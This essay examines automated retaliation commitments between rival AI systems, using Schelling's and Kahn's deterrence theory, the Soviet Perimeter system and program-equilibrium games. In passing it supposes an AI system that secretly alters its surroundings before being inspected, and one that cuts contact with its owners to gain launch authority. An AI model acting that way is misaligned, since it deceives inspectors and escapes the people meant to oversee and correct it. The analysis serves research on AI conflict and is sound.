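# Automated retaliation commitments between rival AI systems and the risk of accidental triggering

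## Deterrence and the problem of believable threats

An automated retaliation commitment is a mechanism that strikes back when certain conditions are met and that its owner cannot, or cannot easily, call off. The idea comes from nuclear strategy: around 1960, American strategists imagined "doomsday machines" that would answer an attack without any human decision, and the Soviet Union later built Perimeter, a system that automated part of that decision. Researchers who study conflict between advanced AI systems now ask whether these systems might bind themselves in similar ways. A rival has little reason to attack if retaliation is certain, but the mechanism may fire when nobody has attacked, with no one able to stop it.

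No AI system is known to have made a commitment to retaliate automatically against a rival, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from nuclear history, formal models, survey experiments and simulations with language models.

### Two systems with nobody above them

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, have conflicting goals. Each can cripple the other by corrupting its software, cutting the power to its data centres, wrecking the factories that supply it, or harming the people and governments on its side. No court or police force can protect either system or award it damages. A strike on a power grid can also hurt bystanders, such as patients in a hospital that shares the grid with a data centre.

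Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, doubts that being very capable is enough to keep AI systems out of fights that leave both sides worse off. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI system with the full range of human mental abilities.) Rational agents can still fight if one hides its strength or determination and the other gambles that it is weak, or if neither can bind itself to a peace that both want. They can also fight if each commits itself to certain demands before it knows the other's commitments, and the demands turn out to be incompatible. Clifton thinks AGIs may be much better than people at making commitments that a rival can check. That would help them commit to peace, but it wouldn't stop them from making incompatible commitments. It could even increase the losses from conflict, because an agent with more believable threats may commit itself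 to carrying them out more often. This argument is theoretical and isn't based on any observed case.

### What a threat has to do

Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening harm that would outweigh its benefit. Compellence, a term proposed by the economist Thomas Schelling, means using a threat to make a rival do something or give something up. *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of Schelling's book *Arms and Influence*, explains that a deterrer can lay a minefield and wait, for ever if possible, while a compeller has to start something, set a deadline, and be able to stop when the rival complies. Either kind of threat also needs an assurance that complying will prevent the harm. "One more step and I shoot" works only on someone who believes he won't be shot if he stands still.

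An automatic mechanism suits deterrence better than compellence because it can sit idle indefinitely while the rival decides whether to cross the line. Compellence is also harder with or without automation. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), a study of automated nuclear threats, attributes this partly to the fact that yielding to a compellent threat is visible, which leaders find humiliating.

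A threat is credible to the extent that the rival expects the threatener to carry it out. Some threats are credible without any effort by the threatener. Schelling observed that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France. Threats are harder to make credible when carrying them out would also hurt the threatener.

### Why a victim might not strike back

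A small game with illustrative numbers shows the difficulty. B must decide whether to strike A. If B strikes, it gains 5 if A does not retaliate and loses 95 if A does. The strike does A damage *L*. Retaliating would lose A a further 2 and repair none of that damage.

| What happens | Result for B, the attacker | Result for A, the victim |
|---|---|---|
| B does not strike | 0 | 0 |
| B strikes, A does not answer | +5 | −*L* |
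| B strikes, A answers | −95 | −*L* − 2 |

Game theorists solve a game like this by working backwards from the end. Once B has struck, A has lost *L* whatever it does next. Retaliating would leave A 2 worse off, so if it considers only what follows from that point, it does not retaliate. B can work this out in advance, so it expects 5 from striking and 0 from holding back, and it strikes. A could do B nineteen times as much harm as B stands to gain, but this does not deter B, because B does not believe that A would do it.

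Now suppose that A has given control of retaliation to a machine that fires after any strike and that A cannot recall. B gets 0 if it holds back and −95 if it strikes, so it leaves A alone, and A loses neither *L* nor the 2. The machine is valuable to A even though A would never want to use it. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) describes the purpose of a strategic threat in this sense, as deterrence beforehand and not revenge afterwards. Retaliation does not have to be certain to deter B, only likely enough that the risk outweighs the 5 B would gain by striking.

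The result depends on the strong assumptions that B knows about the machine and that the machine never fires at the wrong moment. The game also leaves out reputation and anger. In *Herman Kahn*, Wohlstetter (2010) quotes the nuclear strategist's view that if a president's anger cools for long enough to think, revenge may seem to make less sense than "trying to make the best of a bad situation". But anger might not cool in time. Schelling thought it as hard for a responsible government to guarantee its own moderation as to appear irrational on demand, so a human victim's threat probably keeps some credibility even when carrying it out would be foolish. An AI system's preferences might have the same effect. Clifton considers an "unforgiving" agent that would rather punish a rival forever than accept a settlement it dislikes. It would need no machine to make its threats believable, though Clifton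 thinks preferences that extreme are unlikely.

### Chicken, and tying one's own hands

Nuclear strategists often use a second game, called chicken. Two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, but if neither swerves both may die. As Schwartz and Horowitz explain, one way to win is to throw the steering wheel out of the car, because the other driver then knows that only he can prevent the crash. Both drivers have a use for such a commitment, whereas only the victim did in the strike-and-answer game. If both throw out their wheels they collide, so rivals might race to commit first.

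Schelling's own examples are mostly about giving up choices. A general burns the bridge behind his army so that it cannot retreat. One car blocks the road, leaving the other driver with what lawyers call the "last clear chance" to avoid the accident. The American troops stationed in Europe during the Cold War were a "trip wire", since a Soviet attack would involve the United States in the war whether it wished to be or not. Schelling also mentions French commentators who proposed a legal arrangement to put France's nuclear force beyond civilian control, which is similar to an automated retaliation commitment but relies on law and soldiers.

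Verbal threats are easier to make than any of these, but less convincing. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to hold Berlin, "our rockets will fly automatically", and his colleagues around the table repeated "automatically" in chorus. Schelling granted that the performance might have intimidated somebody, but he wanted the United States to have something more reliable than guesses about a president's temper.

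Delegating launch authority to junior officers, putting weapons on high alert and making threats in public all raise the risk of war, but a person still has to decide to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that an automated system goes further, because a computer follows its program even when the result is ruinous, unless someone has programmed it to weigh the consequences. They concede that people must still design the system, switch it on and perhaps choose not to override it. A rival can doubt each of those steps, so automation moves the credibility problem earlier but doesn't remove it.

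### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling argued that a threat nobody would deliberately carry out can still be useful if it "leaves something to chance". Saying "I may retaliate" is normally weak because the speaker may well choose not to, but it becomes believable if the outcome is partly out of the speaker's hands. A war can start through a false alarm (a signal of attack when there was no attack), panic or a misread order, all of which are more likely in a crisis. A country that provokes a crisis therefore runs a real risk of war even if its opponent would never deliberately choose one. Schelling defined brinkmanship as the deliberate creation of such a risk. He described the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper towards the chasm, on which a person may slip despite his best efforts and drag his rival down with him.

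Schelling's purest example is a little black box containing a roulette wheel. The wheel spins once a day, and a losing number starts total war. The rival knows the odds. The owner shows the rival that the box will keep running until the rival meets the owner's demands, and that the owner cannot switch it off. This is an automated commitment used for compellence, and the daily odds of war have to be small so that the rival will probably have time to comply. Schelling added that the more automatic the box is, the less reason the rival has to hold out in the hope that the owner will lose his nerve.

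He also put the danger of accident into a formula. Let π be the probability that the threatener carries out the threat if the rival defies it. Suppose that the probability of carrying it out by accident is proportional to this, and write it as *a*π. The threatener gains 1 if the rival complies and loses *Y* if the punishment happens anyway. The threat is then worth making only if

(1 − *a*π) − *a*π*Y* > 0, or equivalently π < 1 / (*a*(1 + *Y*)).

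If *Y* is 95 and *a* is one tenth, π has to stay below about 0.104. With a firmer threat, the side making it would lose more through accidents than it could gain from compliance. If the rival would give way only to a firmer threat, no threat of this kind is worth making.

The assumption of proportionality is the weak point. Schelling had in mind cases such as a watchdog that is more likely to bite innocent passers-by if it is more willing to bite burglars. A machine's builder can try to weaken that link with better sensors, which would lower *a*.

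### Kahn's doomsday machine

*Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (Kahn, 2014), a magazine reprint of a passage from Kahn's 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, describes an extreme form of automatic retaliation. Kahn, who worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, imagined a device costing perhaps $10 billion whose only function is to destroy all human life. It sits thousands of feet underground. A computer connects it to hundreds of sensors across the United States and sets it off if, say, five nuclear bombs explode over the country. Kahn wrote that, coding errors aside, this would seem to be the "ideal" deterrent against a direct attack.

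He then extended the design to cover lesser offences. In the "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry" version, the computer is well informed about world affairs, and the United States publishes a criminal code for the Soviet Union. If the Soviets break any part of the code, the machine destroys the world. The Soviets would hurry to build their own machine and publish their own code. The two codes would almost certainly conflict, since the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side to build a doomsday machine.

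Kahn described the doomsday machine to show why nobody should want it. It makes deterrence as likely as possible to work, but if deterrence does fail, the failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". Putting a human in charge of the button would not make the machine acceptable, because no country would want to spend billions on giving a few individuals that power over everyone else. Kahn thought most decision-makers would sooner accept a large risk of surprise attack, or accommodate the enemy to the point of surrender. Wohlstetter lists six qualities that Kahn looked for in a deterrent: it should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The doomsday machine does very well on the first four, but it has faults in the last two that come from the same design choice that makes it inexorable.

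A milder version, the "Homicide Pact Machine", destroys only the two enemies. Kahn thought it had many of the same drawbacks in a less extreme form, and considered it dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre. An automated commitment between AI systems would probably be closer to this version, since a system with goals has little use for a weapon that destroys everything.

Stanley Kubrick took the doomsday machine from Kahn for his 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*. The title character praises it as "completely credible, and convincing" because it rules out human meddling. But as Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear planner and colleague of Kahn's, recounts in *Omnicide*, the film's Soviet leader had installed the machine before telling the world. It is set off by a single explosion from an American bomber that a commander sent without the president's authority. Ellsberg argues that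 the United States and Russia each have a real doomsday machine, made up of weapons, people, plans and warning systems on high alert. He uses the term more loosely than Kahn did, since people in those systems still give the order.

### The parts, and how each can fail

Any automated retaliation mechanism has sensors, a rule, a weapon, a lock that prevents recall, and an announcement. The sensors and the rule form the trigger, which starts retaliation if it registers an attack.

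Sensors can raise a false alarm or miss a real attack. A rival or a third party can also feed them false evidence, which is called spoofing, to set off the trigger or stop it from firing. An AI system's sensors would mostly be software, such as intrusion logs and reports on whether its data centres are still running, and an ordinary power cut could look like the start of an attack.

A retaliation rule can be flawed even if the sensors are accurate. Kahn mentioned coding errors, but his five-bomb rule has other defects that correct code would not fix. An enemy could explode four bombs without triggering retaliation. The rule also counts explosions without checking who caused them, so it could lead to misattribution, or blaming a real attack on the wrong party. President Kennedy announced a similar rule during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when he declared that the United States would regard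 any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western hemisphere as a Soviet attack. Schelling noted that the declaration made it somewhat more likely that a single explosion would start a full-scale nuclear war.

A retaliatory weapon has to survive the attack it is supposed to answer, which strategists call second-strike capability. A weapon that an enemy can destroy in a first strike invites that strike, and its owner must fire on early warning or risk losing it. For this reason, Ellsberg blames land-based missiles for most of the present danger of war by false alarm. The opposite fault is a weapon that does far more damage than the threat required, much of it to bystanders.

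If the owner keeps a secret way to open the lock, the rival may suspect it and stop believing the threat, but without one, every mistake in the trigger causes a strike. According to Wohlstetter, Kahn reported that most people preferred a system secure against accidents but open to a clever attack over an invulnerable system with a one per cent risk of accidental war. An owner who installs a strong lock makes the opposite choice and accepts the risk of an accident.

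The rival has to hear the announcement, believe it, and understand what would trigger retaliation. Kubrick's machine failed to deter because the rival had not heard about it. A clear announcement also carries risks. Kahn expected many people to see building a doomsday machine as the most provocative thing an opponent could do short of attacking, and some to see it as more provocative than an attack. An owner who reveals a half-finished machine therefore gives the rival a reason to strike before it is ready.

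## Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating without its leaders

Perimeter is the closest thing to an automated retaliation commitment that any state has built. It was meant to let Soviet missiles answer an American decapitation strike, an attack that killed the country's leaders and cut communications with its missile bases. Beudot dates the start of the work to 1974 and the system's entry into service to 1985 in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, an essay that draws heavily on David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand*. The people who worked on Perimeter say that officers in a bunker would give the order and machines would carry it out, whereas many Western writers have described a machine that would start the counterattack by itself.

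Few Soviet documents on nuclear command are public. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) therefore reconstructs the procedure from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, and parts of the account are inference. One of its main sources is a book by Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on Soviet nuclear command and control.

### From the first warning to the launch

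In peacetime, Soviet missiles physically could not carry out a launch order. The country's leaders first had to unlock the system with what specialists call the preliminary command.

The process would begin with an alarm from early-warning satellites or radars, graded by size from "a single target" to "a massive launch". Officers at the General Staff, the headquarters of the armed forces, would check the alarm and set up a conference call, which probably had to include the head of the Communist Party, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would send the preliminary command from special terminals, the Soviet "nuclear suitcases". This command only opened the channels along which a launch order could travel, so the leaders could send it on evidence too weak to justify a launch.

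The General Staff would then wait for proof of an attack, which normally meant nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If the leaders were still alive, they would decide whether to retaliate. Podvig thinks they might have dismissed a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, as an accident.

If the leaders were dead, the decision fell to officers in a reserve command post. The preliminary command had already authorised them to order a launch, but only if sensors confirmed nuclear explosions and the post had also lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. According to Beudot, the sensors recorded ground tremors, light, radioactivity and air pressure, and three officers kept watch in a spherical bunker deep underground.

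If the officers gave the order, rockets carrying radio equipment instead of warheads would take off. They would broadcast the launch order and authorisation codes for 20 to 50 minutes over the areas where the missiles stood, according to the chapter *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* in *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* (edited by Podvig, 2001). Missiles that had survived in their silos could then launch without any action by their crews.

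Beudot notes that in exercises, many Soviet officers who received a launch order tried to call headquarters to confirm it. After a decapitation strike, nobody would answer, and the missiles might never be launched. The designers solved this problem by using command rockets to bypass the crews, which also removed a check that could have stopped a mistaken order.

### The automatic version and the legend

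An early plan for Perimeter went further and would have let the command rockets launch automatically. Leaders who saw the first signs of an attack could activate the system, and the rockets would launch unless it received an order to stop within a set time. This would have guaranteed retaliation while letting the leaders cancel it after a false alarm. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the planners rejected the idea partly because they feared they might be unable to stop the process once it had begun. Under a timer rule, silence is enough to start a war once the system is on, so a false alarm followed by a broken communication line would have started one.

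That caution fits what is known of the wider design work. Podvig reports, from an interview with a Soviet insider, that the designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Outsiders cannot check whether they succeeded.

The idea of full automation survived the decision. Podvig's *Dr Strangelove meets reality* (2006) presents an internal Communist Party document from 1985 by Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's military industry department. Belyakov complained that a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system", which the top leadership would activate in a crisis, had not received enough attention. He added in brackets that the adversary should be notified. This is the best documentary evidence on whether Perimeter was fully automated. Perimeter entered service that year, and an official in Belyakov's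 position would hardly have complained about neglect of something the armed forces already had. The document does not show what happened afterwards.

Perimeter's last steps were automatic, which is the true part of the legend that a machine decides alone. According to *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026), the American nuclear expert Bruce Blair first revealed the system, with Yarynich as his source, and Yarynich later explained that people in a protected command post made the final decision. The legend still circulates in the Russian state newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, which published Yesina's *Russia has modernised the "Perimeter" nuclear retaliation system* in September 2026. The article claims that software based on artificial intelligence decides whether to launch the command rockets, and that leaders can also set the system on a timer. It gives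 no evidence for either claim, and it quotes a developer called "Vladimir Yarynin", presumably Valery Yarynich.

In 2006, Podvig wrote that Perimeter "did not and does not have" an automatic response. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, allows that the procedure could in principle run without people, needing only confirmation of an attack after the preliminary command. The two statements are compatible because he uses "Perimeter" for the command rockets and "Dead Hand" for the whole approach to command. An automatic mode was technically feasible in the 1980s, but no known document shows the Soviet Union using it.

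### A system to calm its owners

Yarynich and another Russian source, Zheleznyakov, told the journalist Nicholas Thompson that Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes their argument from Thompson's 2009 article in *Wired*.

A leader who receives a doubtful warning, and believes that a real attack would destroy his ability to answer, has to choose within minutes between launching on what may be a false alarm and perhaps never launching at all. In December 1983 the United States began to station accurate Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet planners assumed that they would have only 10 to 15 minutes between detection and impact. Perimeter allowed the leader to activate the system and wait, since retaliation would follow a real attack whether or not he lived to order it, and nothing would happen if the radar had picked up a flock of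 geese. Zheleznyakov said that the point was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists".

Thompson reports in *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine* that Yarynich also liked how the system took what he called "unique responsibility" away from politicians and the military. Some Soviet leaders may have been glad to give up that responsibility. Beudot writes that Leonid Brezhnev was terrified of having to order a retaliatory strike, and that Konstantin Chernenko, who led the country in 1984 and 1985, spent most of his time in office in a hospital bed.

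The argument makes sense, but it rests on what two men said a quarter of a century later, and the pressure on Soviet leaders may have been weaker than they implied. Beudot says that before Perimeter the Soviet Union planned to launch on warning, before the enemy's warheads landed. According to Podvig, however, a government commission in the late 1960s recommended absorbing an attack first and then retaliating, and the Soviet Union considered launch on warning at about the same time and rejected it. He says its radars could not detect incoming missiles early enough for a considered decision, and its planners believed they could still retaliate after an attack. One Soviet document suggests that they expected only about 15 per cent of mobile missile launchers to survive, but thought these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. If Podvig is right, Perimeter made an existing policy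 of waiting workable even if the leaders died, rather than replacing a policy of launching on warning.

Such a system could also make leaders readier to send the preliminary command, if they think of it as the safe choice. Once they have sent it, a nuclear strike requires only explosions, a loss of contact with the leadership and the consent of a few officers.

The Soviet Union told nobody about Perimeter, although a secret device cannot deter an enemy. The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes three explanations from Thompson. The first two are that Soviet officials were secretive by habit and that they worried the Americans would find a way to disable the system if they knew of it. The third, which interested Thompson most, is that the system existed partly to deter the Soviets themselves, so only Soviet leaders needed to know about it for that purpose.

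An announcement also probably would not have worked. Podvig points out that the Soviet Union's 1982 promise never to use nuclear weapons first met considerable scepticism. Belyakov's proposal at least followed the logic of deterrence, since it paired the automatic mode with a warning to the other side.

### The bunker at Kosvinsky Kamen

In September 2026 the Danish outlet Danwatch, the British *Sunday Times* and the Dossier Center, an independent Russian investigative group, published a joint investigation of a command bunker inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. The Russian military calls the bunker Object 1335. According to Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026), its reporters used computer scripts and servers in three countries to collect more than two million Russian procurement documents from a public database.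 The military's purchases for the site between 2018 and 2024 included more than 600 kilometres of electric cable and enough steel to build three Eiffel Towers.

The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026) reports that the documents mention at least 24 underground chambers, and that the main and emergency exits are about 2.5 kilometres apart. It also reports that purchases included earthquake-resistant air conditioning and filters against chemical, biological and radioactive contamination.

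These records show that Russia has built something very large and strong, but they contain little information about how it would order a launch. The investigators relied on articles by Russian officers for that. In 2022 Viktor Khalin, a retired major general, wrote that work was under way to put Perimeter's automation on experimental combat duty at Object 1335. A Colonel Andreyev wrote in 2025 that the site had gone on full combat duty in 2023. In 2026 Khalin added that it had the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike".

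Khalin's account is worth taking seriously because he helped to develop Perimeter and, according to Khodorkovsky, returned in the mid-2000s to lead work on a new control component. Khalin wrote in a newspaper for missile veterans that Russia could now retaliate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. Khodorkovsky explains that in the automated mode a person keeps the final decision and can hesitate or check the information again, while in the automatic mode the sequence runs without a new human decision once its conditions are met. The leadership must first switch the automatic mode on. Khalin did not say that anyone had done so, and as a retired general he may also have wanted foreign readers to take note of the capability.

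Podvig accepts that the upgrade is real and significant, but disputes most news organisations' account that Russia has reactivated the system, because he says Russia never switched it off. His evidence includes a poster that the Dossier Center itself found, about the history of the military unit that runs the site. It dates the first proposals to the late 1970s and the start of construction to 1982, and describes work that continues to this day. He also thinks that the automatic mode already existed in the 1980s, and that nothing in the new material suggests the bunker's function has changed.

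Podvig's argument about reactivation is stronger, because the poster is direct evidence and the procurement records fit an upgrade as well as a revival. It is harder to say whether the automatic mode matters more now than in 1985. Belyakov's complaint shows that the Soviet leadership had not adopted it then, but no comparable document records what the Russian leadership has decided since.

### Where the automation matters

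Podvig doubts that Khalin's two modes differ very much. He argues that if an officer deep inside a mountain has orders to turn a key when a red light comes on, wiring the light directly to the key makes little difference. By that stage leaders have already sent the preliminary command, and nuclear weapons have already exploded on Russian soil.

He worries more about the start of the process, when people and computers assess the early-warning data and leaders decide whether to send the preliminary command. The corresponding danger point in the United States is the assessment of the warning. Computers already do part of this work in both countries, using evidence far weaker than a nuclear explosion. People can also make the process automatic by following the procedure whenever the screen shows an attack, so requiring a human "in the loop" adds little safety if that human always agrees with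 the machine.

In the mid-1970s a technical malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which ran the Soviet land-based missiles. Podvig, who takes the story from Yarynich's book, reports that only one centre, at the division level, put its unit on alert. The others recognised the order as a mistake. Some accounts, including Podvig's 2026 article, call it an erroneous preliminary command, but his longer study notes that Yarynich used that term in a different sense. The order raised the level of alert but did not unlock the missiles, so a launch was less close than the story sometimes suggests.

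The episode still weakens the comparison with the red light. Most of those officers had a procedure and did not follow it, because the order made no sense to them in the circumstances. An officer in the bunker might do the same. Beudot reports that Hoffman thought a well-drilled crew would naturally push the button once its checklist was complete. Yarynich hoped otherwise, and called the crew a "last layer of sanity", since its members might see no point in destroying the other half of the world. No one has seen a crew face that choice. The value of keeping a crew there depends on how likely it is to refuse a bad order, but also a good one, because doubts about the crew make the threat less credible.

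### The proposal for an American dead hand

The American defence analysts Lowther and McGiffin argue in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019; also carried by Air University as *America needs a dead hand*) that the United States may need a comparable system. They write that engineers designed much of the American command system when Soviet missiles would have come from deep inside Soviet territory, which gave the United States time to react. Since then, they note, countries have developed hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles with nuclear warheads, and military uses of artificial intelligence. An attack might now arrive before the president could make a considered decision and get the orders out.

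O'Brien replied within a month in *Whither Skynet?* (2019). He accepted that America's rivals were modernising their arsenals and that Russia was fielding some exotic new weapons, but argued that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue".

The history of Perimeter gives a reason to side with him, at least against any system that fires before the warheads land. Such a system would have to judge the early-warning data by itself, which is the step Podvig considers most dangerous to automate. The Soviet Union had even less warning time than the United States, and it responded by preparing to retaliate after an attack. It hardened its silos, built reserve command posts and found a way to deliver the launch order after the warheads had landed.

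Lowther and McGiffin could answer that waiting works only if a command post and enough weapons survive, and that the new weapons threaten those as well. That would be a reason to protect them better, or to have a backup that acts only after confirmed explosions, as Perimeter does. Researchers have begun to use survey experiments to study the separate question of whether an automated threat would deter an enemy better than a human one.

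### What carries over to AI systems

Perimeter is only a partly automated retaliation commitment, because leaders must unlock it and officers must give the final order. Any lesson drawn from Perimeter for AI systems is an argument by analogy.

The argument about restraint applies well to AI systems. A system that detects a possible attack on its data centres can wait to find out what is happening if it trusts a backup to retaliate after its own destruction. This benefit holds even if the rival does not know about the backup. The division into stages could also apply. The weapon would be inert in normal times, a warning would unlock it, and firing it would require much stronger evidence.

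Perimeter's sensors are harder to copy. Very few things other than a nuclear explosion produce shock, light and radioactivity together, whereas an attack on an AI system is easy to confuse with an ordinary fault. Perimeter's two main conditions, explosions and loss of contact, are also unlikely to occur together in peacetime. For an AI system, a single power cut could both shut down its hardware and sever contact with its owners, so requiring both signals would add much less protection against accidental triggering.

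An AI system might also not have anything like the officers who ignored the mistaken order. Each command centre had different people, who could ask whether the order made sense. Thirty copies of the same model, given the same false input, might well all make the same mistake. To reduce this risk, designers would have to deliberately use different models or keep people in some of the positions.

Perimeter gave its officers the power to launch when their superiors fell silent, and its designers could assume that the officers did not want that power. An AI system under the same rule might want it if its goals differed from its owners', and would then have a reason to cut its connection to them.

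A secret retaliation mechanism may reassure its owner, but to deter a rival, an AI system would have to reveal the mechanism and show that it works. The Soviet Union never tried to do this with Perimeter.

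## How an AI system could bind itself and prove it to a rival

Researchers have proposed several ways an AI system might commit to retaliating and prove that commitment to a rival. The evidence is mostly theoretical, apart from some experiments with language models and security hardware.

### Ways of binding

*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* (Leskelä, 2020) surveys how powerful AI systems might make promises and threats that others believe. The most direct way is for system A to give itself the goal of retaliating even when retaliation brings no benefit. This is hard to undo because an agent with that goal has no reason to change it. However, people who can retrain A or shut it down could still undo the commitment, so its rival B has to check those people as well as A.

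B also has to find the new goal inside A. Training produces enormous networks of numbers that even their makers understand poorly, unlike the compact designs that early writers on AI safety often imagined, whose goals another system could read. Leskelä suggests that people could be better at judging one another's honesty than separately trained AI systems, since people share an evolutionary history and adapted to living together. A system might rebuild itself to be readable, but it could have secretly changed something in its surroundings beforehand.

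A could instead hand the decision to a successor or a separate program, which economists call strategic delegation. For example, a company can instruct a manager to keep it in a market regardless of profits, which makes a rival's threat to drive it out less effective. The arrangement is hard to undo if A cannot dismiss or overrule its delegate. B must verify both the delegate's instructions and that A cannot control it. A delegate as complex as A is no easier to understand than A, so one option is to train the delegate for a single negotiation while B watches.

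A simple device is easier to check than an intelligent delegate. It could not represent a complicated trade agreement, but it could encode a short instruction such as "if attacked, strike back". Leskelä concludes that simple mechanisms suit destructive threats, while most other methods favour cooperation because they need the other side's help. The target of a threat has little reason to cooperate with a burdensome inspection that would make the threat more believable. This applies more to extortion than to deterrence, because a rival considering an attack badly needs to know whether the retaliation device works, even if it dislikes the device.

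Letting B inspect a copy of A could reveal a commitment that A has already made, but it would not itself bind A. B could run the copy in invented situations, including one in which A has just suffered an attack. B then has to verify that the copy matches the system that controls the weapons, and that the copy cannot tell a test from a real attack.

A third party could also vouch for A or hold the key to its device. A could then not easily undo the commitment without the third party's help, but B would have to verify that the third party is competent and independent. Leskelä imagines an arbiter with far more computing power than any of the rivals, who build it together so that none of them can secretly bias it. The arbiter might need an enormous advantage to understand the systems it inspects, since scientists have mapped the 302 neurons of the nematode worm *C. elegans* and still mostly cannot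 explain how they produce its behaviour. An arbiter might also refuse to certify threats, because most of its users would lose from extortion.

A can bind itself through its reputation, which needs no special technology. A keeps its word because others would stop trusting it if it did not, and B only has to check A's record. But an agent can behave honestly while the stakes are low and break its word when they are high. A war that might destroy one side also leaves few later dealings in which a good reputation would be useful. A reputation for retaliating is especially hard to build, since A has to carry out threats that harm itself and survive the response.

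### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have studied what agents could achieve if they could prove their commitments perfectly. In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard worked on the idea in the 1980s, and Tennenholtz generalized it in *Program Equilibrium* (2004).

Tennenholtz began with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Both players submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits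 a different program, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by being the only one to switch, so the pair of programs is a program equilibrium.

By the general theorem, programs in any game of this type can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could still get if the others punished it as severely as possible. These outcomes include peaceful and fair ones, but also extortion, in which one side surrenders nearly everything to avoid punishment.

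### A retaliation program at work

The strike-and-answer game shows how such a program could deter an attack. B gains 5 from an unanswered strike and loses 95 if A answers. A loses *L* from a strike and another 2 from answering it. A submits this program:

```
Read B's program.
Work out what it will do, given that it can read this one.
If it will strike, strike back.
Otherwise, hold.
```

| B's program | What A's program finds | Result for B | Result for A |
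|---|---|---|---|
| Always hold | No strike | 0 | 0 |
| Always strike | A strike | −95 | −*L* − 2 |
| Strike only if A would not answer | No strike | 0 | 0 |

B can do no better than 0, so it submits a program that holds. A also gets 0, the best result it can get, so it has no reason to switch.

Deterrence is only one possible result. If A submits "always hold" and B submits "always strike", neither can gain by changing its program alone, since answering the strike would lower A's payoff by another 2. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that equilibria of this kind always remain equilibria when players submit programs instead of choosing actions directly.

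The last program in the table also raises a technical problem, because A's program has to work out what B's will do, and that depends on what A's will do. If each ran the other to find out, neither would ever finish.

Tennenholtz avoided this by having programs compare their texts, but *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) calls the method brittle because both players must submit exactly the same program. A retaliation program built this way would attack a peaceful rival if their programs differed by a single character.

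*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies programs that simulate the opponent but sometimes stop early. A retaliation program like this would hold fire without simulating the rival with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulate the rival and copy its move. Two such programs always hold fire, because the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that does so without simulating further. If ε is one in twenty, a rival that always strikes gains 5 one time in twenty and loses 95 the other nineteen, an average loss of 90, so the threat is only slightly weaker than certain retaliation. The method is harder to run with three players, because each simulation may start two more.

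### When proof of an attack is self-fulfilling

Another solution is to have each program search for a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, of what its opponent will do. The designer must choose what the program does if it finds no proof. Duclaux and colleagues compare two such programs in the prisoner's dilemma. DupocBot defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect, so it resembles a retaliation program that stays peaceful until it detects an attack.

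When DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, because CupodBot cannot prove within its search limit that DupocBot will defect. Defecting by default protects DupocBot from exploitation, but a retaliation program built the same way would strike any rival whose cooperation it could not prove.

Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs. This follows from Löb's theorem. Roughly, if a formal system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, it can prove the statement. A proof that DupocBot will cooperate with its copy would cause DupocBot to cooperate, so the proof exists.

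Duclaux and colleagues also show, with computer-checked proofs, that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout both programs swaps the outcome. Two copies of CupodBot therefore defect against each other, each because it can prove that the other will. In this model, two programs meant to stay peaceful unless they can prove the other will attack end up attacking each other.

These are short, idealised programs that choose at the same moment, so the result does not predict how real AI systems would behave. It does show a flaw in the natural-sounding rule "strike if the rival will strike", which does not distinguish an unprovoked attack from the rival's own retaliation. A device that waits for an actual attack would avoid the loop, but it would need sensors to detect one. Program games do not model sensors or the false alarms they produce.

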